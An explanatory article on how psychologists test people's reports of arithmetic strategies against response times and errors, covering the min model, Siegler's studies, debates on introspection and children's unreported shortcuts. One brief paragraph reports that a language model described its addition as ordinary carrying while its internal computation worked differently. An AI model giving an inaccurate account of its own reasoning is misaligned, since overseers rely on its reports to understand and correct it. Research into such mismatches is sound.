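# Checking verbal reports of arithmetic strategies against response times

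## How a report of a calculation can be checked

People who have just worked out a sum can usually say whether they counted, made a ten first, or simply knew the answer. Such a statement about a particular problem is called a strategy report. Psychologists collect these reports from children and adults to learn how people do arithmetic, but they disagree about how far to believe them, because nobody can watch another person add in their head. The reports can be checked indirectly because there are only a few sensible ways to solve a small sum, and they take different numbers of steps, each of which takes time. Researchers can therefore use the reported method to predict how long the answer should take and which mistakes are likely, then compare these predictions with the person's response times and errors.

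### Four ways to solve 3 + 6

A child can solve 3 + 6 in several ways. The most laborious is to count everything from one: "1, 2, 3" for the first number and then "4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9" for the second, nine counts in all. In the min strategy (short for "minimum"), the child starts at the larger number and counts up by the smaller one. *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988) gives the example "6, 7, 8, 9", which is three counts because the 6 is only the starting point. In decomposition, the child replaces the problem with easier ones whose answers they already know, so 3 + 6 becomes 3 + 3 + 3, or 7 + 8 becomes 7 + 7 + 1. Counting and decomposition are both procedures, meaning methods that work out the answer in steps. The remaining possibility is retrieval, in which the child recalls the answer from memory without calculating.

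Checking a child's report requires response times from several problems, because the number of counts changes differently from one problem to the next for each method. It is hard to tell the methods apart from a single time, since a slow child making three counts with the min strategy may take as long as a quick child who counts everything and makes nine.

| Method | 3 + 6 | 6 + 3 | 9 + 1 | 5 + 5 |
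|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting everything from one | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Counting on from whichever number comes first | 6 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Min strategy | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Retrieval | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Changing 3 + 6 to 6 + 3 halves the number of counts for a child who always starts from the first number, but makes no difference to a child who uses the min strategy. Decomposition has no row in the table because its steps depend on which easier problem the person picks. It should be quick for problems close to a double or a ten, and its times need not increase with the size of either number. Retrieval involves no counting, so its times should be roughly the same across problems, at least if the person has learned all the answers equally well.

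Mistakes can also help check a report. A child can make a mistake at any count, so a counting method should produce more errors on problems that need more counts, and the wrong answers should be close to the right one. For example, a child who solves 3 + 6 by counting on from 6, but treats the 6 as the first count, says "6, 7, 8" and answers 8. In a clearer example from Siegler, children who make mistakes working out 8 × 4 by adding fours tend to add one four too few or too many, which gives 28 or 36, or make a small addition error and get something like 33.

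Error patterns can support a child's report, but they seldom show by themselves which method the child used, because children make the same kinds of error when they retrieve an answer as when they count. Siegler explains this by proposing that children associate a problem with every answer they have given to it, including wrong ones, so 5 + 3 is linked to 6, 7 and 9 as well as to 8. A child who once miscounted may therefore later remember the wrong answer. The same history makes retrieval harder on problems that were once hard to count, which is one reason to expect even remembered answers to come a little more slowly for larger numbers.

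### The min model

Suppes and Groen (1967), in *Counting Models for Performance Data Addition Facts*, turned these step counts into a formula. They imagined a counter that a child can set to any starting number and then raise by one as often as necessary. Setting the counter takes a fixed time α, whatever the number, and each increase takes a further time β. A child who raises the counter x times therefore needs

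T = α + βx

in total. Suppes and Groen compared five models that differ only in x, because the counter may start at zero, at the first number, at the second, at the smaller or at the larger. Starting at the larger number gives the min strategy.

On three separate days, thirty first graders solved the 21 possible problems with sums up to five, answering each by pressing one of six buttons. The children made too few errors to analyse, so the models were compared on the average times for correct answers on the third day. The min model fitted best, with about 3.3 seconds for everything apart from counting and 0.7 seconds for each count.

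Suppes and Groen cautioned that other models could explain the response times. A model in which the child looks up the answer in a mental table could predict exactly the same times, given suitable assumptions about how long the scanning takes. Special rules for adding 0 or 1 might also explain the pattern, because the smaller number in these sums is never more than 2. Suppes and Groen further pointed out that different children might solve the same problem in different ways, although the calculation assumed that they did not.

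In 1972 Groen and Parkman published the study that made the min model famous. In plain terms the model is

response time = a + b × (smaller number)

where b is the time for one count and a covers everything else, such as reading the problem, finding the larger number and giving the answer. Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013), in *On the problem-size effect in small additions*, recount the results. Among first graders working on problems up to 5 + 4, the smaller number was the best predictor of response time, and b came to 410 milliseconds. On that figure a first grader should take about 0.8 seconds longer over 4 + 3 than over 6 + 1, although both make 7, and should need the same time for 4 + 3 as for 5 + 3. Doubles such as 3 + 3 broke the pattern. Children answered them quickly whatever their size, and Groen and Parkman concluded that the children were retrieving those answers.

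Adults' times also rose with the smaller number, but b was only 20 milliseconds, which would mean fifty counts a second. Groen and Parkman judged that implausibly fast for counting, and suggested that adults retrieve the answers to small sums and count only on the roughly 5% of trials when retrieval fails. If adults count at the first graders' rate of 410 milliseconds per count on those trials and show no slope on the rest, the average slope is 0.05 × 410, or about 20 milliseconds.

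Psychologists call the rise in response times and errors with larger numbers the problem-size effect. Barrouillet and Thevenot describe it as one of the most robust effects in the study of arithmetic, but its cause in adults is still in dispute. They doubt that a shallow slope rules out counting. For checking reports, the most useful part of Groen and Parkman's proposal is that adults mix strategies across trials. If that is right, the slope of 20 milliseconds is an average that doesn't describe any single trial.

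### Sorting the trials by what people say

Average response times can hide a mixture of strategies. To separate the strategies, a researcher asks the person after each problem how they solved it, groups the trials by reported strategy, and examines each group's response times separately. This assumes that the reports are useful, and they might not be for two separate reasons.

One question is whether a report is veridical, meaning that it correctly describes the method the person used on that trial. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) distinguish errors of omission, where people leave out thoughts they had, from errors of commission, where they report thoughts they did not have. Their experiment found signs of both when students added three three-digit numbers in their heads. Students who gave a concurrent report, speaking their thoughts while they worked,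 made about 10 statements per problem. Those who gave a retrospective report, just after answering, made 7.6 if they could see only their answer and 13.3 if they could see the problem again. The lower retrospective figure suggests that students forgot some of their thoughts, and the higher one suggests that they reworked the problem and reported that instead. Neither interpretation is certain, because there is no perfect record of the students' thinking to compare with the reports.

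The other danger is reactivity, in which the request for a report changes the person's performance or method. Russo and colleagues found that speaking aloud lowered accuracy on these additions by 14 percentage points. A reactive report can still be fully veridical, because it can accurately describe a method that the person would not have used without the request. Checking veridicality therefore does not remove this danger.

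Response times can be used to check whether a child's reports of strategies are true. Suppose a child solves a hundred problems and says "I counted up from the bigger number" after forty of them, "I counted from one" after thirty, and "I just knew it" after the rest. If the reports are true, response times should rise steadily with the smaller number in the first group and with the sum of the two numbers in the second. The third group should show a much shallower slope, or none. The min formula, which predicts response time from the smaller number, should therefore fit the first group well and the other two badly. This contrast is stronger evidence than a good fit in any one group. Siegler sorted young children's trials this way in 1987 and found this contrast.

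Sorting response times by children's reports and then using those times to check the reports is not circular. A child who says "I counted up from the bigger number" has said nothing about how response times rise with the smaller number, and would find it hard to produce the right slope on purpose.

Trials that children describe as counted are slower on average than trials they describe as remembered, but this is weak evidence that the reports are accurate, because people fit their method to the problem. Siegler notes that young children retrieve most often when both numbers are small and count from one mainly when both are large. The trials reported as counted therefore contain the harder problems, and would be slower for that reason alone. A child who said "I counted" after every sum that looked hard, and "I knew it" after every easy one, would produce the same gap whatever method they had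 used. So would a child who noticed that an answer had been slow to arrive and inferred that they must have counted.

Average speeds can also mislead when the reports are true. Kindergarteners and first graders use the min strategy much more on 9 + 1 than on 5 + 5, where they more often count from one. A comparison of the two strategies' average times is therefore largely a comparison of 9 + 1 with 5 + 5. Young children also find it harder to count on from 5 than to count up from 1, and they take longer over each step. The min strategy is therefore not always the better choice on 5 + 5, even though it requires half as many counts.

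A good test has to account for differences between problems and between children. *Third graders' verbal reports of multiplication strategy use* compared the reports of 106 Dutch children with their response times, accuracy and types of error. The analysis controlled for features of the problems and for each child's mathematical and verbal ability, and the reports were still largely consistent with the known patterns.

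Response times can check a report only if the problems are ones for which rival methods predict different times, and on small sums the predictions are often too similar. In an experiment with 20 adults that Barrouillet and Thevenot re-examined, response times correlated at .78 with the smaller number, at .74 with the sum and at .78 with the square of the sum. Theorists had used the correlation with the square of the sum as a sign that adults search a mental table of facts, but the three correlations are too close to show whether these adults were searching or counting.

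Response times vary a good deal from trial to trial for reasons unrelated to method, so a single time can rarely confirm or refute a single report. Even a clean result applies only to a group of trials with the same reported method. The group's times might still follow the formula well if a few children misdescribed a few trials.

### Whether people have access to their own methods

The practical question of how to check these reports is tied to an older dispute about whether people can observe their own thinking at all. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. The paper opens with questions such as "How did you solve this problem?" According to Nisbett and Wilson, a person who answers such a question draws on a theory, usually unspoken, about what would plausibly lead to such a result.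 If the theory happens to fit the case, the report is correct, but only incidentally.

In an experiment published in 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person holding one to reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. Most people failed to find the hardest solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging. Maier then walked past and casually set a cord in motion, and people typically had the idea within 45 seconds. When asked where it came from, they said such things as "It just dawned on me", and even under persistent questioning fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord. Maier also tried a decoy, a weight twirled on a cord, which he had shown to be useless as a hint. Everyone who saw the decoy before the real hint credited the decoy. The people who correctly mentioned the moving cord may therefore also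 have been guessing at a likely cause.

A schoolchild knows that children count and that adults know their sums by heart. The child could use this knowledge alone to give sensible reports, many of them true, so checking whether reports are plausible will never reveal whether they came from general knowledge. Sorting the trials by reported strategy and comparing response times has a better chance, because a child cannot tell from general knowledge which of two attempts at the same sum involved counting.

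Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied with a model of how people produce reports. In this model, people can report what they attended to while solving the problem, meaning what passed through short-term memory (which later writers mostly call working memory). They cannot report processes that left nothing there. Inaccurate reports arise when an experimenter asks for information that the person never attended to and the person has to infer it.

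On this view, Nisbett and Wilson described a real failure but drew too broad a conclusion from it. Ericsson (1987), in *Theoretical Implications from Protocol Analysis on Testing and Measurement*, concedes much of their case. Many people asked for a word beginning with "a" say that "apple" simply came to mind. If then asked why, they may well suggest that they learned it with the alphabet, and Ericsson agrees that this speculation is no more reliable than a bystander's.

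Ericsson and Simon used arithmetic to show which steps of thinking people can report. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 mentally must hold a series of intermediate results in short-term memory, such as the 3 to carry from 7 × 5 and the partial product 315, and can report all of them. Ericsson prints a transcript of a person multiplying 36 by 24 aloud, which consists almost entirely of such items, including "carry the 2". For 3 + 4, Ericsson and Simon assumed that adults look the answer up in long-term memory, so a person could mention only the two numbers, the plus sign and the 7. As a skill becomes automatic with practice, its steps run faster and stop passing through short-term memory, and the person can no longer describe them.

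The same model implies limits on timing. Fazio, DeWolf and Siegler (2016), in *Strategy Use and Strategy Choice in Fraction Magnitude Comparison*, take two rough limits from the later book by Ericsson and Simon (1993), *Protocol Analysis*. Solving the problem should take more than about a second, long enough to leave something in working memory, and the person should report within about ten seconds, before that content fades. A first grader who counts three steps at 410 milliseconds each spends over a second on the counting alone, and so meets both limits if asked at once. Adults may answer too quickly to meet the first limit. The students whom Barrouillet and Thevenot studied took 590 to 770 milliseconds on average to answer sums of numbers from 1 to 4, including reading and speaking. When an adult says "I just knew it" after so short a time, the statement is good evidence that the person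 noticed no steps, but much weaker evidence that no steps occurred.

Ericsson and Simon regarded a detail that a person volunteers as stronger evidence than a "yes" to a leading question, because anyone can say yes without remembering anything. For example, a child who says "6, 7, 8, 9" unprompted tells the researcher more than one who only agrees that they counted. Ericsson and Simon were also wary of questions about a whole session, such as "How did you do these tasks?", because these invite people to theorise about their habits instead of recalling a particular trial.

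Ericsson and Simon treated a verbal report as behaviour to be explained, like a response time or an eye movement, so their model does not require researchers to take reports on trust. Russo and colleagues found that speaking aloud changed people's accuracy in choosing between two gambles, a task on which the model predicted no such effect. They concluded that theory alone cannot guarantee a report and that each kind of task needs its own empirical check. For mental arithmetic, response times and errors provide one.

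Researchers can also check whether a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, accurately reports how it did a calculation. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its answer to 36 + 59 as ordinary addition with carrying, but its internal computation used parallel pathways, one of them approximate.

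## Children's reports sorted trial by trial

For about fifteen years after Groen and Parkman's study, psychologists widely believed that first and second graders solve small additions by the min strategy and that older children remember the answers. The evidence looked strong because, as Siegler recounts, response times had risen with the smaller number in groups and in individual children, in Europe and North America, and in ordinary and special education. In a study published in 1987, he measured response times and also asked the children how they had solved the problems.

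The children were in kindergarten, first grade and second grade. Siegler first averaged their times over all trials, as was usual, and the averages again rose in a straight line with the smaller number. From this alone he would have concluded that the children consistently counted up from the larger number. But they reported doing so on only 36% of trials. On the others they reported counting from one, decomposition, retrieval or guessing. Most children reported at least three of the five approaches, so the variety did not come merely from pooling children who always counted with children who always remembered.

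Siegler then grouped the times by the strategy the child reported on each trial. On trials where children reported the min strategy, the min model explained 86% of the variance in response times, more than in the data as a whole or in earlier studies. (Variance measures how far the times spread around their average. A model that explains all of it predicts every time exactly.) For each other strategy, the model explained less than 40%. Siegler concluded that the min model is wrong as a general account of how young children add, because they use the min strategy on only about a third of trials.

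### How an average can imitate the min model

An invented example shows how response times from a mixture of strategies can fit a model that assumes only one. Suppose some children need 2 seconds to read a problem and say the answer, plus half a second for each count. They try four problems ten times each, and all four add up to 9. Retrieval takes 2 seconds on every problem. Counting from one always takes nine counts, so it takes 6.5 seconds. Only the time for the min strategy depends on the smaller number.

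| Problem | Retrieval | Min strategy | Counting from one | Average of all ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 1 | 6 trials, 2 s each | 4 trials, 2.5 s each | none | 2.20 s |
| 7 + 2 | 5 trials, 2 s each | 4 trials, 3.0 s each | 1 trial, 6.5 s | 2.85 s |
| 6 + 3 | 4 trials, 2 s each | 4 trials, 3.5 s each | 2 trials, 6.5 s each | 3.50 s |
| 5 + 4 | 3 trials, 2 s each | 4 trials, 4.0 s each | 3 trials, 6.5 s each | 4.15 s |

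The averages fit the formula 1.55 + 0.65 × (smaller number) perfectly. A researcher who had only the last column would infer that the children count up from the larger number on every trial, at 0.65 seconds per count. In fact they count up on 40% of trials and take 0.5 seconds per count, which adds only 0.2 seconds to the average each time the smaller number goes up by one. The other 0.45 seconds is added because, from each row to the next, one trial in ten changes from retrieval to counting from one and so takes 4.5 seconds longer.

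The average times could still fall on a straight line even if the children never used the min strategy. Suppose they remembered the answer to 8 + 1 on nine trials out of ten, to 7 + 2 on eight, to 6 + 3 on seven and to 5 + 4 on six, and counted from one on the rest. The average times would be 2.45, 2.90, 3.35 and 3.80 seconds, which lie exactly on a line.

Once the researcher sorts the trials, the times for retrieval and for counting from one stay flat, and only the min times rise. Each child mixes methods, so testing children one at a time would not have revealed this. The same mixing explains how the min model could fit individual children as well as groups.

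The example depends on children switching to a slower method as the smaller number grows. Real children do something similar, but if they mixed the methods in other proportions, the line would bend. A mixture therefore does not always produce the straight line that the min model predicts.

### Whether the choice of problems explains the result

Because children chose methods to suit the problem, Siegler's groups of trials contained different problems. Children in all three grades used the min strategy most when one number was very small and the other was much larger. The difference in problems could have produced part of the contrast between 86% and 40%, whatever methods the children had actually used.

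The low figures are more doubtful. If most of the trials that children describe as remembered come from problems such as 2 + 1 and 2 + 2, the smaller number hardly varies across them. No formula based on that number could then explain much of the variance in response times, even if the children had secretly counted. Siegler partly meets this objection by reporting that the min model also did poorly on these trials compared with other predictors, but a predictor that varied more across the same problems would have had an advantage.

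The figure of 86% is much harder to explain away. The smaller number tends to be small in problems on which children favour the min strategy, so its range is narrow in this group too. A narrower range usually weakens a correlation, but here the fit improved, which makes sense if sorting by report removed trials on which the children had used another strategy.

The children also probably did not infer their method from how long they had taken. If a child had said "I knew it" after quick answers, "I counted up" after slower ones and "I counted from one" after the slowest, the trials labelled "I counted up" would all have taken about the same time, and the size of the smaller number would have explained little of the variation in their times.

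Some reports could still be false even when the fit is close. In the invented example, suppose that one in four of the trials that children described as counting up were really retrieval, and that this rate was the same on every problem. The average time in that group would be 2 + 0.375 × (smaller number), which is still a perfect line but with a shallower slope. When researchers fit average times for each problem, a steady rate of misreporting changes the apparent speed of counting but need not worsen the fit. Siegler reports that a variety of measures indicated that children used the five strategies on the trials where they said they had. The evidence supports that conclusion well for the groups of trials, but less well for each trial within them.

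In 1997, Siegler and Patrick Lemaire introduced the choice/no-choice method, a more direct way to correct for people using different strategies on different problems. In one condition people choose their strategy freely, and in each of the others they must use one assigned strategy on every problem. The forced conditions show how fast and accurate each strategy is on the whole set, including problems on which people would normally avoid it. Siegler and Lemaire tried the method with adults aged about 20 and about 70, who solved long multiplications mentally, with a calculator, or with pencil and paper. About ten years later, *Strengths and Weaknesses of the Choice/No-Choice Method in Research on Strategy Use* reviewed the studies that had used the method.

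A researcher could use the method to check strategy reports. If children can choose any strategy and truthfully say "I counted up", their times should match their own times when told to count up. This check is harder with mental strategies than with calculators. An experimenter can see whether someone is using a calculator, but cannot make a child remember an answer the child doesn't know, and may not notice if a child told to count remembers the answer instead.

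### Subtraction

Siegler took the argument to subtraction in 1989, in a paper called *Hazards of mental chronometry* (chronometry is the study of thinking through response times). Psychologists already had a counting model of subtraction, which Barrouillet, Mignon and Thevenot (2008), in *Strategies in subtraction problem solving in children*, trace to an experiment by Woods, Resnick and Groen in 1975. Second and fourth graders solved 54 single-digit subtractions, and their times suggested that they counted in whichever direction was shorter. For 9 − 2 a child would count down two steps, "8, 7", and answer 7. For 9 − 7 the child would count up from 7, "8, 9", and answer 2 because that took two steps. For a problem m − n the model is therefore

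response time = a + b × (the smaller of n and m − n)

where a and b have the same meaning as in addition. The model carries the same risk, because a mixture of strategies might produce the same average times.

Later studies did find mixtures, but the proportions varied widely. In a separate study, also from 1987, Siegler gave 25 small subtractions to five- and six-year-olds, who retrieved 58% of the answers. In 2001, Robinson found that fifth graders used retrieval on at most 37% of very simple subtractions. Older children are unlikely to remember fewer answers than kindergartners, so the two studies may have defined retrieval differently.

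In studies of adults, the reported rate of retrieval can depend heavily on how retrieval is defined. In two studies, people reported retrieval on 73% and 82% of easy subtractions. A third study found 97%, but that figure included trials on which people had used the matching addition, such as solving 7 − 3 by remembering that 3 + 4 = 7.

Barrouillet and colleagues recorded these two methods separately. They gave French third graders subtractions made by reversing the additions from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9, and each child solved 40 of them over two sessions a week apart. After each answer, the screen showed a character deep in thought to cue the child to explain how they had reached the result. The experimenter recorded retrieval if the child said something like "I knew that" and showed no sign of counting. If the child mentioned the matching addition, again without signs of counting, the trial went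 into a separate category. If the child whispered or kept track on their fingers, the experimenter recorded calculation.

Under these rules, a child's behaviour can overrule a report of retrieval but not a report of counting. If a child says "I knew that" while moving their lips, the trial is not labelled as retrieval. Silent counting reported in the same way is still labelled as retrieval, and the rules cannot detect when a child remembers an answer but claims to have counted.

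The children reported retrieval less often than they reported using the matching addition, and less often than third graders had reported retrieval for addition. They mostly reported it on problems in which they took away 1 or were left with 1. These reports are easy to believe because the answers are next to a number in the problem, but a single count would also be quickest and easiest to overlook on these problems.

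The study included a check that did not depend on timing. The children took two tests of working memory, in which they remembered letters or numbers while counting dots or reading letters aloud. In the earlier study of addition, children with better working memory had reported retrieval more often and had been faster at both retrieving and calculating. The same pattern appeared in subtraction. This supports the children's reports, although more able children might also be more willing to say that they simply knew an answer.

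The children's errors also bear on the 1975 counting model, under which 12 − 9 and 12 − 3 each take three steps and so should be equally hard. The problems included both versions of each pair, so difficulty should have been equally related to the number taken away and to the answer. Instead, it correlated at .63 with the number taken away and at only .19 with the answer. Either the children often didn't choose the shorter count, or they made more mistakes counting up than counting down by the same number of steps.

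In *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems*, two trained judges sorted children's descriptions of their strategies into five categories and agreed on 97% of problems. For example, a child who described solving 24 − 3 as "24, 23, 22", with the answer 21, was classified as counting. This agreement shows that the descriptions were clear, but not that they were true, because judges can also agree about a clear description of something that never happened.

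### Multiplication and the evidence of errors

Children who cannot yet remember the answer to a multiplication problem most often use repeated addition, which for 8 × 4 means adding eight fours. Helen Reed and four colleagues tested children's reports of such methods in *Third graders' verbal reports of multiplication strategy use*. The children explained their method after giving each answer. The analysis accounted for mathematical ability, verbal ability and how quickly each child could turn written letters into sounds, because all three can affect the relation between strategy and performance.

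The children's reports were largely consistent with the known patterns of speed, accuracy and errors, and the researchers concluded that the reports are useful for assessing how children multiply. This check may be partly circular, because earlier researchers had established some of these patterns by sorting trials according to what children said. If children everywhere misdescribed their methods in the same way, a new group's reports could match the known patterns and still be wrong. The agreement is most convincing for patterns also supported by other evidence, such as observations of children counting on their fingers.

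Errors can fit a child's reported strategy without confirming it. Answers of 28, 36 or 33 to 8 × 4 all make sense if the child said "I added fours", but children make the same types of error when they retrieve answers. Siegler points out that adults under time pressure do too.

His computer simulation of children's arithmetic quantifies the idea that children remember their past mistakes. The chance of retrieving an answer is the strength of its link to the problem divided by the total strength of all the problem's links. If the link between 2 + 1 and 3 has a strength of .80, and all the links for 2 + 1 total 1.00, the program retrieves 3 on 80% of attempts. It states the answer only if the link is stronger than a set threshold. Otherwise it chooses a strategy again, and may choose counting. Each time the program states an answer, right or wrong, the link between the problem and that answer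 gets stronger.

The program usually recovers from early errors. In one simulation it got 8 × 9 wrong on eight of its first ten attempts, but by the end of learning it answered correctly on 99% of trials. Repeated addition had produced 72 more often than any other single answer, so the link to 72 became the strongest.

Error rates are not much better than individual errors at distinguishing repeated addition from retrieval. Among third and fourth graders, the chance of doing repeated addition correctly on a problem was highly correlated with the chance of retrieving its answer correctly. Children can therefore be expected to make more mistakes on harder problems whichever method they use.

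An error is usually better evidence against a report than for it. If a child claims to have added eight fours and answers 12, the child more likely added 8 and 4 by mistake than stopped after three fours. An answer of 28 fits the claim, but the child could also be remembering an earlier miscount. Response time can help distinguish the two, because a child who answers 28 almost at once has not had time to add seven fours, while one who takes ten seconds may have.

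### Practice curves

A related test looks at how people speed up with practice. On many tasks the improvement follows a power law, in which people gain a great deal at first and less and less later on:

T = B × N^(−α)

Here T is the time on the Nth attempt, B is the time on the first attempt, and α sets how quickly the times fall. If the first attempt takes 10 seconds and α is 0.5, the fourth takes 5 seconds and the sixteenth takes 2.5. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line,

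log T = log B − α log N

with a slope of −α. But people often change methods as they practise. Someone who has worked out 45 × 27 several times may start to remember the answer, and a single smooth curve would then run together two methods with different speeds.

In 1998 four psychologists reanalyzed data from four experiments on mental arithmetic to see whether the law describes practice on a task or practice on a strategy. In three of the experiments, people solved two-digit problems such as 45 × 27, some of which came up many times. People had 850 milliseconds after seeing each problem to press a button showing whether they would retrieve the answer or calculate it. They then had about a second to give a retrieved answer, or about 18 seconds to calculate one. The psychologists fitted one curve to all of a person's times on a type of problem, then a separate curve to the times for each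 strategy the person chose.

In the averages over all participants, a single curve explained at least 99.8% of the variance, so the averages did not show the mixture of remembering and calculating. For individual people, the psychologists examined 46 sets of trials in which the person had chosen each strategy at least 30% of the time. In every set, separate curves for the two strategies predicted the times better than the single curve did. Adding them to the single curve explained on average between 27 and 51 percentage points more of the variance, depending on the experiment and type of problem. People switched between remembering and calculating two or three times per problem on average, so the separate curves did not simply describe an early phase and a late one.

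Unlike a child's report, these button presses came before the answer, so people could not have worked out their strategy from how long the answer took. But by allowing so little time for retrieval, the experiment itself increased the difference between the two kinds of trial. The retrieval and calculation curves differed reliably only in overall speed, not in slope, so much of the better fit may just reflect that remembering was faster. An independent analysis published the year before, with information about strategy on only a third of trials, had found that separate curves explained no additional variance.

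The fourth experiment gives a cleaner comparison, because the experimenter knew when the method changed. A man called G.G. practised mental multiplication for more than 600 sessions. After the 500th he learned a new method that worked only for problems with a two-digit multiplier, and his reports in later sessions, some of them concurrent, showed that he kept using it. Fitting separate curves to the old and new methods improved the fit in all eight conditions with two-digit multipliers. It made no difference in six of the ten conditions with one-digit multipliers, where nothing should have changed. The exceptions are a problem, because one of them showed a larger gain than any condition in which G.G. had actually changed his method. The psychologists suggested that he had also begun to remember parts of the easier problems, which would be an untaught change of strategy.

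*The Roles of Modeling, Microanalysis and Response Strategy* makes the same case against averaging over strategies with another study of skill learning, and cites Siegler's 1987 paper as an earlier demonstration.

### Working out the strategy without asking

These studies all start with people's verbal reports and then examine their response times. Mistry, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling latent cognitive, metacognitive, strategic, and affective processes underlying children's problem-solving*, instead built a statistical model that estimates a child's strategy on each trial from response times and accuracy alone. In the model, every child starts by trying to remember the answer. A child who hasn't remembered it by a certain point may keep trying, start counting or switch to decomposition. That point varies between children and between problems.

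The researchers applied the model to 105 second and third graders and compared its estimates with strategy reports collected separately. Across problems, the inferred and reported strategies correlated at .89. Problem difficulty alone could produce much of this agreement. On hard problems, children respond more slowly and more often say "I counted", and the model tends to classify slow trials as calculation. The two measures would therefore correlate across problems even if many individual reports were wrong.

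Agreement was much weaker for individual children. Mistry and colleagues measured it with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Tau between the model's estimates and the same child's reports was .19. This low figure doesn't necessarily mean the model is inaccurate, because tau between a child's reports on one set of problems and the same child's reports on another set was only .28. Tau between different children's reports was −.23, so both figures reflect something particular to each child.

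Mistry and colleagues regard the result as a reason to trust the model where reports are hard to collect, such as inside a brain scanner. They also consider young children's reports unreliable, but their comparison cannot show how unreliable, because the children gave the reports on different trials from those the model analysed. To identify a false report, a researcher needs both the report and independent evidence from the same attempt. Siegler had both when he heard children start counting at the larger number and then say that they had counted from one.

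## Children who used a shortcut before they reported it

The children Siegler overheard were in a study of how children first learn the min strategy. Siegler and Eric Jenkins chose nine four- and five-year-olds who showed no sign of knowing the strategy and gave them seven addition problems a day for about 30 sessions. They filmed the children at work and asked them after each problem how they had solved it. Seven of the nine discovered the min strategy. Some realised that they were doing something new and more efficient, but others, including those who claimed to have counted from one, were unaware of any change.

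A recording of this kind is stronger evidence against a report than a response time, because anyone can hear the method. What the children meant is still in some doubt, since a five-year-old might say "I counted from one" to mean only "I counted". The check also works only with children who count aloud. To catch a false report from a silent child, researchers need a problem on which a single response time can identify the method, which is rarely possible with small sums.

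### A problem with a fast and a slow solution

Psychologists call problems of the form A + B − B, such as 18 + 5 − 5, inversion problems. A child who notices that the fives cancel can say "18" at once. A child who doesn't may count up five from 18 and then back down five, which makes ten counts. In a chapter of Kail's *Advances in Child Development and Behavior* (2005), Siegler and Roberto Araya put second graders' counting at roughly one second per count, so the calculation should take about ten seconds longer than the shortcut.

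Some children do something in between, which psychologists call negation. They add B by counting on their fingers, then put all the fingers down together and say A. With a and b as in the min model, the three methods predict these response times:

- computation: a + 2bB
- negation: a + bB
- shortcut: a

If a is 2 seconds and b is 1 second, 18 + 5 − 5 would take 12 seconds by computation, 7 by negation and 2 by the shortcut. Only the shortcut time stays the same when B gets larger.

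Bisanz and LeFevre used this logic in 1990 to compare inversion problems with standard problems of the form A + B − C, where the shortcut doesn't work. They found that only around 40% of children from first to fourth grade relied on the shortcut. Many second graders therefore had not yet discovered it, and a researcher who tested them often enough might see when they did.

### The eight-week experiment

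Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, followed German second graders through that discovery. In a pretest, 39 children solved ten inversion problems and ten standard problems. The researchers dropped the eight who already used the shortcut, and the other 31 went on to seven more sessions, one a week.

The researchers randomly assigned these children to two conditions. In the second, third, fourth and sixth sessions, children in the blocked condition solved 20 inversion problems, while children in the mixed condition solved 10 inversion and 10 standard problems. Both groups had the same mixture in the fifth and seventh sessions. The last session added new problems that looked similar. The shortcut works on some of these, such as A − B + B, but fails on others, such as A + B + B.

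Siegler and Stern used the two conditions to test the hypothesis that a strategy becomes more active in a child's mind as the child keeps meeting problems that suit it. They supposed that the child first uses the strategy without awareness and later with awareness. If so, children in the blocked condition should discover the shortcut earlier and report it sooner after first using it.

After each answer, the child explained how he or she had reached it. The researchers then combined this strategy report with the response time:

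| Response time | Child claims to have calculated | Child reports the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds or less | "Unconscious shortcut" | Shortcut |
| More than 4 seconds | Computation | "Computation/shortcut" |

A trial counted as negation when the child's words and behaviour showed that the child had added the first two numbers but not subtracted the third.

Siegler and Araya use "unconscious" narrowly, to mean that a child cannot put the strategy into words, and they acknowledge that this definition has limits. They observed children answering too quickly to have calculated and then claiming to have calculated. The term "unreported shortcut" describes this without assuming anything about awareness.

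Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut before they first reported using it. Response times averaged 12 seconds on the three trials before a child's first unreported use of the shortcut and 2.7 seconds on the trial itself. Times on later shortcut trials stayed between 2 and 3 seconds and did not change when children began to report using it. The children's method had therefore changed several trials before their reports did.

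In the blocked condition, children reported the shortcut soon after they first used it. Half did so by the fourth trial after first use, and 80% did so within five trials, according to *Unconscious Insights*, a later article on the experiment. Children used the shortcut without reporting it on 80% of the three trials just before their first report, compared with 9% of this group's trials in the whole experiment. The 9% figure somewhat exaggerates the contrast because it includes the many later trials on which children reported the shortcut.

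Random lapses in reporting would not produce this order. If children had forgotten to mention the shortcut 30% of the time, only about 30% of them would have failed to report their first use. Almost 90% failed to report it, yet once children in the blocked condition had reported the shortcut, they kept reporting it quite consistently for the rest of the session.

Over the whole experiment, response times and verbal reports disagreed on about one trial in eight in each condition. Children used the shortcut without reporting it on 9% of trials in the blocked condition and 3% in the mixed condition. They answered slowly but reported using the shortcut on 3% of blocked trials and 9% of mixed trials. Siegler and Araya explain that on these slow trials, children had usually begun to add and then answered "A" before finishing, so they left the abandoned calculation out of their reports.

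### Other reasons for leaving out the shortcut

Children who used the shortcut but said "I added and then took away" almost always reported the shortcut three to five trials later, in the same session and in answer to the same question. At first, a child might have known that the fives cancel but suspected that skipping the calculation was cheating, since schools teach children to calculate, or might have lacked the words to explain the cancellation. Siegler and Araya reply that neither explanation can account for the timing, because the later reports show that the same children had the words and were willing to use them.

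Other evidence also suggests that the second graders did not lack the words to report the shortcut. In a 2000 experiment by Klein and Bisanz, preschoolers watched an experimenter add chips to a hidden pile and then take some away, and had to make their own pile match. On about 30% of trials with no visible working, the children volunteered that they didn't need to count because the two numbers were the same. Second graders should be able to express the same idea.

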